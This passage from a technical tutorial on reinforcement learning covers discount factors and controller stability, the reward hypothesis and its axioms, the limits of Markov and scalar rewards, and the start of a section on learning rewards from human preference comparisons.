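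A discount factor above the threshold can also usefully break ties in favour of shorter routes, as in the maze with a prize at the goal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to encourage efficient reasoning, and shows that any finite collection of problems has a single critical $\gamma$ above which the optimum with discounting is also optimal without it.

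### A regulator that lets the deviation grow

The one-dimensional regulator from the discussion of costs has the dynamics $x'=1.2x+u$ and the step cost $x^2+u^2$. With a discount, the optimal cost is still $px^2$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$px^2=\min_u\left[\,x^2+u^2+\gamma p(1.2x+u)^2\,\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u=-\frac{1.2\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}\,x,\qquad x'=\frac{1.2}{1+\gamma p}\,x,\qquad p=1+\frac{1.44\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}.$$

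The deviation shrinks only if $\gamma p>0.2$. When $\gamma p=0.2$, the last equation gives $p=1+0.288/1.2=1.24$, so $\gamma=0.2/1.24\approx0.161$. Since $\gamma p$ rises with $\gamma$, the optimal controller does not stabilise the system for any $\gamma$ up to this value.

| $\gamma$ | Optimal control | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-0.12x$ | $1.08x$ |
| 0.161 | $-0.20x$ | $1.00x$ |
| 0.5 | $-0.54x$ | $0.66x$ |
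| 0.9 | $-0.76x$ | $0.44x$ |
| 1 | $-0.79x$ | $0.41x$ |

At $\gamma=0.1$ the deviation grows by 8% per step forever, but the discounted total is only $1.15x^2$, because the discount weights shrink much faster than the deviation grows.

The threshold depends on the cost weights. With the cost $x^2+\rho u^2$, the same algebra gives a threshold of $0.2\rho/(1+0.24\rho)$. That is 0.02 for $\rho=0.1$, 0.59 for $\rho=10$ and 0.8 for $\rho=100$. An engineer who raises $\rho$ to protect a weak motor can therefore discount less before reaching the threshold.

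A typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 would be safe in all these cases. But $\gamma$ applies at each step, so in a controller that acts 1,000 times a second, $\gamma=0.99$ gives a cost one second ahead a weight of about 0.00004.

### Worse than no controller

In the regulator, a small $\gamma$ produces too little control. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a two-dimensional example in which the control itself does the damage:

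$$x_1'=-0.97x_1+2u,\qquad x_2'=3.88x_1+0.97x_2-u,$$

with the step cost $2x_1^2+3x_2^2+5u^2$. Left alone, this system settles, because its two eigenvalues are −0.97 and 0.97. The optimal controller is stable for $\gamma$ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

At $\gamma=0$ only the present step counts, so the controller does nothing and the system settles by itself. With a slightly larger $\gamma$, the controller pushes $x_2$ down to lower the cost of the next step. The same push raises $x_1$ by twice as much as it lowers $x_2$, and one step later $x_1$ feeds back into $x_2$ multiplied by 3.88, which raises the cost. When $\gamma$ is above 0.12, the controller gives this later cost enough weight to avoid causing it.

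### What the discounted value certifies

Without discounting, the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function and proves that the controller is stable. With discounting, the Bellman equation $J(x)=c+\gamma J(x')$ rearranges to

$$J(x')-J(x)=\frac{(1-\gamma)J(x)-c}{\gamma}.$$

So $J$ falls only if the step cost $c$ is larger than $(1-\gamma)J(x)$. The regulator at $\gamma=0.1$ does not meet this condition, and $J$ rises as the deviation grows.

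De Brusse and colleagues explain that the discounted $J$ is a Lyapunov function for a damped version of the system. In a quadratic cost, discounting has exactly the same effect as multiplying the state at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t/2}$. The discounted problem is therefore an undiscounted problem for a system in which every step shrinks the state by an extra factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. The real system lacks this damping, so its state can grow by a factor of nearly $1/\sqrt\gamma$ per step, which is about 3.2 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 1.005 at $\gamma=0.99$.

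They then compare tests for whether the real system is stable. The dynamics are $x'=Ax+Bu$, the step cost is $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, the optimal control is $u=Kx$ and the discounted cost is $x^\top Px$. For matrices, $M\succ N$ means that $x^\top Mx>x^\top Nx$ for every nonzero state $x$.

| Test | What it establishes | Range certified in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $Q+K^\top RK\succ(1-\gamma)P$ | $J$ falls at every real step | 0.97 to 1 |
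| $Q+\gamma^2PBR^{-1}B^\top P\succ(1-\gamma)P$ | Stability, even if $J$ sometimes rises | 0.30 to 1 |
| Some quadratic correction to $\gamma J$ makes it a Lyapunov function | Stability, exactly | Below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The second and third tests are new. An older, stricter version of the first test drops the term $K^\top RK$. In the one-dimensional regulator, that version certifies only $\gamma>0.306$, while all three tests in the table give the true threshold of 0.161. The difference in two dimensions arises because $J$ can rise temporarily even when the system is stable.

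An engineer who knows $A$ and $B$ doesn't need these tests, since the eigenvalues of $A+BK$ determine whether the system is stable. The tests are meant mainly for using a learner's approximate value function as evidence of stability. In noisy nonlinear systems, the state may never settle. For these systems, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property, recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a region around the target. The discount factor is the adjustable parameter in this guarantee.

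### Finding a stable controller anyway

If a problem requires a low $\gamma$, an engineer can restrict the search to stabilising rules. De Brusse and colleagues offer two convex optimisation problems that do this. The first minimises an upper bound on the cost from a given starting state, and the second minimises the rule's distance from the unstable optimum. In their example, the first design's cost is up to 30% above the optimum, while the second's is less than 0.1% above it at every $\gamma$.

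They also modify policy iteration. Each round mixes the current stable rule with the one ordinary policy iteration would choose, giving the new rule a small enough share to keep the mixture stable. The cost never rises from one round to the next.

However, a rule with near-optimal discounted cost can still control the system poorly. In the regulator at $\gamma=0.1$, a rule that multiplies the deviation by 0.999 at each step has a discounted cost only about 0.6% higher than that of the unstable optimum, but it takes about 4,600 steps to reduce a deviation to 1% of its original size.

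The damped system also helps learners that have no stable rule to start from. In the regulator, doing nothing has an infinite undiscounted cost, which gives a learner no indication of how to improve. At $\gamma=0.5$ the cost of doing nothing is $3.57x^2$, and reducing it leads to $u=-0.54x$, which stabilises the real system. The learner can then raise $\gamma$ to 1. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) proves that raising $\gamma$ in stages works for linear systems. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to controllers that observe only some outputs of the system, where gradient descent may not reach the best rule.

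### Certificates for learned controllers

A neural network trained with a discount has a value function, but generally no proof of stability. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax what the proof requires. An ordinary Lyapunov function $V$ has to fall at every step. Theirs has to satisfy

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i V(x_i)<V(x),$$

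where $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the next $M$ states and the weights $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and average at least 1. At least one of the next $M$ values must then be lower than the present one, although $V$ may rise in between.

They first try this on the system $x'=2x+u$ with unit costs, where the optimal controller is stable for $\gamma$ above 1/3. An earlier method, which adds a quadratic term to the value function, certifies stability only above 0.809. Looking two steps ahead lowers that to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. (The second test of de Brusse and colleagues gives exactly 1/3 here, but it requires the solution of the discounted Riccati equation.)

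For learned policies, Long and colleagues add a neural network's output to the learned value function and train a second network to choose the weights. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for three pendulum controllers and at all 1,000,000 for two cartpole controllers. Sampling doesn't prove that the condition holds everywhere, and the researchers exclude a small ball around the target because trained policies often settle near it rather than exactly on it. On other tasks, they trained the controller and the certificate together and used a formal verifier. Using three steps instead of one roughly doubled the verified region for a pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged it by only about 10% for path tracking and a two-dimensional drone. Verification also took longer.

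A designer can also choose a reward that makes the discount harmless. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a control Lyapunov function, a function $V$ that some controller can reduce by at least a fraction $\lambda$ at every step. The step cost is $V(x)$ plus a penalty whenever $V$ falls more slowly than that. The controller that reduces $V$ never pays the penalty, so

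$$J^*(x)\le\frac{V(x)}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)}.$$

The cost of the present step is at least $V(x)$, and therefore at least $\big(1-\gamma(1-\lambda)\big)J^*(x)$, which is more than $(1-\gamma)J^*(x)$. $J^*$ therefore falls by at least the fraction $\lambda$ at every step, by the rearranged Bellman equation. This holds for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, at least near the target.

An ordinary quadratic penalty may not qualify as such a $V$. In de Brusse's example, the state cost at $(1,0)$ is 2, and no control can keep it below 25 at the next step. In practice, engineers also add an effort penalty, and the theorem then requires $\gamma$ to be high enough relative to that penalty.

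Olkin and colleagues used these rewards to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a walking gait, and its motion converged to the gait from a standing start. Their proofs assume an optimal policy, which training only approximates, but they also show that the state still ends up near the target if the learned controls stay close enough to the optimal ones. The proofs don't yet cover the impacts of the feet hitting the ground during walking.

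### Averages instead of discounts

Another way to keep an endless total finite is to minimise the average cost per step, which needs no discount factor. The two approaches are closely related, and *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses the fact that $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value approaches the average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the robot that stays in cell 0, this product is 1 at any $\gamma$.

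Schwartz's R-learning (1993) adapts Q-learning to this objective. According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), the learner chooses actions as in Q-learning but updates its table with the difference between each reward and its current estimate of the average reward.

Averages also have problems. If the robot can stop for good in cell 5, every policy that gets there has an average cost of 0, even one that wanders for a million steps first. The average can also jump. Suppose the robot leaves cell 0 with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise bumps into the wall. Its average is 0 for any positive $\varepsilon$, because it eventually arrives, but 1 at $\varepsilon=0$. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient, and that the Bellman operator for averages is not a contraction.

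This may be why discounting persists even where people care about average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests discounted algorithms because researchers understand them better, but judges them by their average reward. *EVAL* (2025) suggests that a lack of successful algorithms has held back the average-reward approach.

### One trial or endless repetition

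Average cost suits a robot that repeats its task forever. Georgiev and colleagues ask when the best policy for endless repetition is also the best for a single trial. When the robot reaches the goal, it receives a bonus $B$ and returns to the start, which takes one step. A route that costs $L$ and takes $S$ steps, including the reset, has an average cost per step of $(L-B)/S$.

Let $L^*$ and $S^*$ describe the cheapest single trial. It remains best under repetition if its average is no higher than that of any other route or of any loop that avoids the goal. Solving these inequalities for $B$ gives three conditions:

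- For every slower route, $B\ge(SL^*-S^*L)/(S-S^*)$.
- For every faster route, $B\le(S^*L-SL^*)/(S^*-S)$.
- For a loop with an average cost of $\bar c$, $B\ge L^*-S^*\bar c$.

In the corridor, $L^*=15$ and $S^*=6$. Staying in cell 0 has an average cost of 1, so the bonus must be at least $15-6=9$. Suppose there is also a lift that goes directly from cell 0 to the goal at a cost of 20. The lift is worse for a single trial, but it takes only two steps including the reset, so the bonus must also be at most $(6\times20-2\times15)/4=22.5$.

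| Bonus | Average cost of walking | Of the lift | Of staying | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 7.5 | 1 | Stay |
| 15 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Walk |
| 30 | −2.5 | −5 | 1 | Lift |

When the bonus is large, the lift is worth its higher cost because walking delays the next bonus. If every move has the same cost, the lowest-cost route is also the fastest, so with any positive bonus the same route is best for one trial and for endless repetition.

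## Which goals can a reward function express?

In the corridor, a low discount factor made the robot abandon its goal, but the designer could still write that goal as a sum of step rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

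"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines a goal as a preference relation over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is at least as good. The hypothesis says that for every such relation there is a reward whose expected total ranks policies in the same way. This is false in general, and the paper's theorem gives the exact conditions under which it is true.

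### Four axioms and a reward with a perfect memory

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which turns preferences into utilities, requires four properties:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other. If each is as good as the other, the person is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preferences that run in a circle.
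- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of the same alternative C doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Every history $h$ then has a utility $u(h)$, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. A reward is then easy to construct, by paying the agent the change in utility after each step $t$:

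$$r(t;h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

If the reward at each step is the change in the utility of the history so far, and that utility starts at zero, the rewards add up to the utility of the final history. For instance, if the goal is to see as many different rooms of a museum as possible, the reward is 1 for entering a new room and 0 for entering one already visited.

So the hypothesis is trivially true for any preference that obeys the four axioms, if the reward can depend on the entire past. The museum robot, for example, has to remember which rooms it has seen. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and a preference must satisfy another axiom to be expressed this way.

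### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. Let $t$ be a single step, and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. Under the axiom, putting $t$ in front of both histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

Preferences between lotteries can express this without any utilities. With $\gamma(t)=1$, the person is indifferent between two coin tosses:

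- heads gives $t$ and then A, tails gives B;
- heads gives $t$ and then B, tails gives A.

Both tosses give A half the time, B half the time and the extra step half the time. They differ only in which history the step delays, and the axiom requires the person not to mind, even if A is far better than B. With $\gamma(t)=\tfrac12$, the delayed history needs a probability of two thirds, and the other one third, to produce the same indifference. In terms of utility, the condition is

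$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

The Markov reward theorem says that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each kind of step such that

$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and expected utility reproduces the preferences. The proof is short. Let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ alone. The condition above then becomes the equation in the theorem. Conversely, if utilities have this form, $r(t)$ cancels when we subtract $u(tB)$ from $u(tA)$, which leaves the condition.

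The discount in this theorem comes from the preferences. A constant discount below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant discount of 1 gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. An engineer who lowers $\gamma$ to make training more stable is therefore changing the goal. The theorem also explains why adding a constant to every step's reward was dangerous in the corridor. Once the empty history is assigned a value of 0, multiplying all the step rewards by the same positive factor is the only change to them that keeps the preferences the same.

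A designer whose preferences obey the axioms can work out the reward $r(t)$ and the discount $\gamma(t)$ from very short histories. Doing $t$ once has utility $r(t)$ and doing it twice has utility $r(t)(1+\gamma(t))$, so dividing the second by the first gives $1+\gamma(t)$ whenever $r(t)$ isn't zero. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that sorts one-step and two-step histories by preference, then finds the break-even lotteries between them.

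### Steps that raise the stakes

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had started from a weaker axiom, memorylessness, under which the past does not affect which of two futures is better. It leads to the same equation, except that the multiplier $\gamma$ can be any positive number, including one above 1. To get an undiscounted sum, they needed a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom without the upper limit on $\gamma$, and that additivity is equivalent to the case $\gamma=1$.

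A multiplier above 1 at some step increases the weight of the rewards that follow. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this can be rational, as long as the weight of later steps shrinks in the long run. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Pitis gives the possible walks utilities that satisfy all seven of the paper's axioms, and shows that no Markov reward with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1 reproduces those utilities. Rewards fitted to the best policy rank two of the other walks in the wrong order.

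For any fixed $\gamma$, Pitis constructs a reward that gives the correct optimal policy and optimal values. The reward is $U^*(s,a)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected $U^*$ of the next state, where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally.

For example, an agent in state 2 can do a job well, which is worth 10, or badly, which is worth 0. In state 1, it can leave, which is worth 10, or go to state 2 by a step that doubles the value of the job. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for going is $20-0.9\times10=11$, and the reward for leaving is 10.

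| Behaviour from state 1 | True utility | Value under the constructed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go, then do the job well | 20 | 20 |
| Leave | 10 | 10 |
| Go, then do the job badly | 0 | 11 |

This reward produces correct behavior only in an agent that can do the job well. An agent that can't should leave, but the reward favors attempting the job and doing it badly. The designer also has to know the optimal utilities before writing the reward, which for a hard problem means having already solved it.

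### Keeping to one side

Reward functions cannot express some goals, even with flexible multipliers. For example, suppose a cart always alternates between hall 1 and hall 2, whatever it does. In each hall it can keep left or right. The building's manager wants it to use the same side in both halls but doesn't mind which side.

Write $V(L,R)$ for the value of keeping left in hall 1 and right in hall 2, and so on. If the cart starts in hall 1, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in the two halls, then

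$$V(i,j) = r_1(i)+\gamma r_2(j)+\gamma^2 r_1(i)+\cdots = \frac{r_1(i)+\gamma\, r_2(j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the values of the other two:

$$V(L,L)+V(R,R) = V(L,R)+V(R,L).$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward separates the two groups for any $\gamma$ below 1. For example, rewarding the cart for keeping left makes $(L,L)$ the best policy but $(R,R)$ the worst.

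*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the mirror image of this result, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. It also gives the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. The paper's other counterexample, in which a reward must distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, is less troubling. The two policies produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

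A more general argument also shows what goes wrong. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy. If every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, improving an acceptable policy never produces an unacceptable one. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. This is impossible for $(L,L)$ and $(R,R)$, because every such path passes through a mixed policy.

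Abel and colleagues use this to turn the question into a linear program. The program compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. It either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the list of acceptable policies. They ran it on 200 random sets of policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer needs to know where the agent will be used.

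The manager can still get the intended behavior from the cart by remembering which side it last took and giving a reward of 1 whenever it takes that side again. This breaks an assumption that ordinary learning algorithms rely on, because the reward for keeping left in hall 2 is now 1 on some trips and 0 on others, depending on the previous side, which the cart's state doesn't include. Adding the previous side to the state fixes this but increases the number of states from two to four.

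### A budget as well as a reward

A constrained MDP has a reward to maximise and at least one other signal whose expected total must stay within a limit. That signal is usually called the cost, whereas control engineers use "cost" for the total they minimise.

Suppose a delivery robot may use at most 5 units of energy per day on average, and has three options:

| Option | Parcels delivered | Energy |
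|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 8 |
| Side street | 4 | 5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The main road is over budget, so the side street is better. But if a coin is tossed each morning and the robot stays at home on heads, the main road uses 4 units on average and delivers 5 parcels, while the side street uses 2.5 units and delivers 2. The main road is now within budget and delivers more, so it is better. Mixing each option with the same alternative, staying at home, has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal.

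Continuity also fails, because no lottery between the two roads is exactly as good as staying at home. The side street is better than staying at home, but it uses the whole budget, so even a tiny chance of taking the main road instead makes the plan inadmissible.

The standard reply is to subtract a penalty for energy and maximise parcels minus $\lambda$ times energy. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) builds rewards as weighted sums like this, fitting the weights to people's preferences. One argument it cites for them is that penalty terms can stand in for constraints. In the example, the best plan takes the main road on five days out of eight and stays at home on the rest, for an average of 6.25 parcels and exactly 5 units of energy. If $\lambda$ is below 1.25, the robot takes the main road every day. If it is above 1.25, the robot never leaves home. At exactly 1.25, both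 options and every mixture of them tie for the best score, 0, so the reward doesn't favour the best plan over taking the main road every day. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing, in 2020, that constrained problems can't in general be reduced to a single reward like this.

Enlarging the state helps if the energy limit applies to each day separately, because the designer can include the remaining energy in the state and rule out moves that would exceed it. If the limit applies to average use, whether the robot may take the main road today depends on how likely it was to stay at home. Bowling and colleagues discuss a further axiom, sequential consistency, under which the choice after a given history shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. Anyone who finds that axiom compelling has a reason to distrust average limits, although a fleet operator with a fixed electricity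 contract may still want one.

### Objectives with no exchange rate

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical. The obvious reward is a weighted sum of the three, but its weights fix the rate at which the taxi trades one for another.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that some good compromises are not optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4, so no weights make the balanced policy optimal. A designer who cares most about whichever objective scores lower would still choose it.

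How much this matters depends on whether the designer cares about averages or individual runs. Choosing between the extreme policies by coin toss gives (5, 5) on average, which beats the balanced policy on both objectives. If every run has to be balanced, the coin toss doesn't help, but the designer can keep both running totals in the state and give the smaller one as the reward at the end. The balanced policy is optimal under this single reward.

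Strict priorities are harder to express. A taxi that puts safety first would never accept any extra risk of an accident to save time. This violates continuity, because no chance of an accident is small enough to break even with a minute saved. If the reward counts an accident as 1,000 lost minutes, the taxi will accept a one-in-2,000 risk of an accident to save one minute. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough weight on accidents will rank them correctly. How large it must be depends on the smallest difference in risk between the policies, so a change to the task can make the chosen weight too small. Abel and Ho list strict priorities among the goal languages that can express more than a Markov reward, and mark them as unsuitable for dynamic programming. Constrained and risk-sensitive goals can also express more, but still allow dynamic programming.

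*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on the possibility that virtues such as happiness and justice can't be compared. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one pays a dollar more, while someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. The second person's preferences violate completeness, and a single reward can't represent them.

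Keeping several reward signals separate avoids some of these limits. The cart can have one signal that gives 1 for keeping left in hall 1 and $-1/\gamma$ for keeping left in hall 2, and a second signal that is the negative of the first. If the manager requires both totals to be at least zero, only $(L,L)$ and $(R,R)$ qualify. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. To use such a reward, the designer must give up at least one of the axioms.

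### Aversion to risk

Bowling and colleagues describe a game that first pays 0 or 1 at random and then lets the player choose to receive 0 or 1 more. Suppose the objective is the mean total minus 2.5 times its variance. A player who always takes the 1 ends up with 1 or 2 and scores $1.5-2.5\times0.25=0.875$. A player who takes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always ends up with 1 and scores 1. This second policy is the best, but the player must know the first payment to follow it. If the state doesn't include that payment, no Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one, because a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that uses only the state.

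Adding the first payment to the state solves that problem. But penalising variance is a strange goal, because a player who has just won 1 turns down another 1 to keep the total steady. The objective also violates independence, since it ranks 2 for certain above 1 for certain, but 1 for certain above a coin toss between 1 and 2.

A more sensible way to be cautious is to maximise the expected value of a utility that flattens out, such as the square root of the total reward. This objective obeys the four axioms, so the trivial reward described earlier exists, and the only history it needs is the running total. The designer adds that total to the state and sets the new reward at each step to the increase in its square root. After 1,000 steps with original rewards of 0 or 1, the running total has 1,001 possible values, compared with $2^{1000}$ possible reward sequences.

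Enlarging the state doesn't let a reward express every attitude to risk that people have. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of \$1 million, common to both options, replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Holding both preferences therefore violates the independence axiom, and no utility fits them, however the state is enlarged. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from their behaviour, and their theorem concerns only the goals, so one could treat these choices as mistakes. But if the person endorses both choices on reflection, a designer who writes a reward for them must override at least one of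 those preferences.

### How much does the agent have to remember?

Enlarging the state has been the most successful reply so far, but it is practical only if the addition is small. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest addition for problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whichever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step. Under Haskell's axioms, merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still allows the preferences to be evaluated step by step. With some further conditions on which actions are available, it also gives a Bellman equation.

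If a cart must keep to one side throughout and its manager regards any switch as total failure, three memory states are enough: left so far, right so far, and already switched. This is true even though there are more than a million possible histories after 20 halls. Other preferences require far more memory, and a preference that depends on every detail of the past requires the full history.

Haskell's Bellman equation is also more general than the usual one, because it can combine the present and the future by rules other than addition and evaluate random outcomes by rules other than expected value. It therefore gives a condition under which dynamic programming can work, and this condition is weaker than requiring a reward that adds up over time.

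### When the agent supplies the randomness

Many current algorithms, including the soft actor-critic method mentioned earlier, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus aids exploration, but it conflicts with independence. Suppose two actions are each worth 10. In the soft Bellman equation, the value of having the choice is

$$V = \frac1\beta \log\left(e^{10\beta}+e^{10\beta}\right) = 10+\frac{\log 2}{\beta},$$

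or about 10.69 with $\beta=1$. If a coin toss in the environment picked one of the two actions, the value would be 10, even though the outcomes would have exactly the same probabilities.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by treating chance and choice differently. Independence applies to lotteries that the environment imposes. An agent that makes the choice itself could still have done otherwise, and the extra 0.69 is the value of that option. Pitis then adds two axioms for choices. Monotonicity says that better actions are more likely, and that improving an option never makes a choice less valuable. Independence of irrelevant alternatives has one part for probabilities and one for values:

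- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.

With three or more actions, these assumptions imply the Boltzmann policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, and the soft Bellman equation. The exponential comes from the first step of the proof. If $\psi(d)$ is the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by $d$, then comparing three actions in pairs gives $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

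Pitis acknowledges that the axiom about values is strong and that much of the result depends on it. Both parts of the axiom are implausible when actions resemble each other. If a menu lists one of the two actions twice, the Boltzmann policy chooses that action two thirds of the time instead of half, and the value rises from 10.69 to 11.10, though the agent can't do anything new. An entropy bonus therefore gives the designer a different ordering from the one the reward alone implies. The bonus is also never negative and stops when the task ends, so it can favour long episodes, just as adding a positive constant to the reward at every step can. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the bonus, and Pitis shows that the policy's actual return never falls as $\beta$ rises.

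### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed a different hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods for the general problem of maximising it will also solve the special cases.

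Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They agree that maximising a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and even a form of language. But they think social intelligence and the full range of human language involve conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today without losing their trust. They also argue from biology, noting that animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, each with its own urgency.

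The biological argument isn't strong evidence against a single reward, because a reward can depend on the state of the body. Food can count for more when the animal is starving, and relief from pain can count for more when it is injured. The argument about changing goals is better. An agent that observes several signals separately can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, whereas an agent that has only seen the sum has no record of the parts. But this argument is about learning, and would apply even to goals that a single reward expresses perfectly.

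The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Sutton's older hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, and the five axioms settle that for anyone who accepts Bowling and colleagues' definitions. Silver and his co-authors asked what abilities would emerge from maximising a reward, and a reward might well produce an intelligent agent even if it could not express what its designer wanted. Vamplew and colleagues raise this possibility when they argue that, even if a single reward did lead to general intelligence, building it that way would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

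Abel and colleagues count the reward hypothesis as the third of their dogmas but criticise it less than the other two. They want researchers to know the five axioms and to check whether the goal satisfies them each time they write a reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses its axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was never meant to describe.

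## How are comparisons turned into a reward or a policy?

Even if a goal satisfies all five axioms, someone still has to specify the rewards. A designer who can't write them down can show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The standard method assumes that people make mistakes, and make more of them when the two behaviours are close in value. The scale of the fitted reward comes entirely from this assumption. A newer method fits a policy to the answers without a separate reward function.

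### Why people compare instead of scoring

A judge has to keep the same scale in mind to score behaviours consistently, and that scale can drift over a long session. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They then tested whether perfectly accurate scores would be more useful than comparisons. In simulated robot tasks, a reward model learned much better from comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied widely in size. In Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign,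 neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

People can't give any kind of feedback at every step, because a learner may need thousands of hours of experience. The reward model generalises from a small number of judgements, so it can supply an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward at every step.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Let $A$ and $B$ be two segments, and let $\hat R(A)$ be the sum of the fitted rewards $\hat r$ over the steps of $A$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers $A$ as

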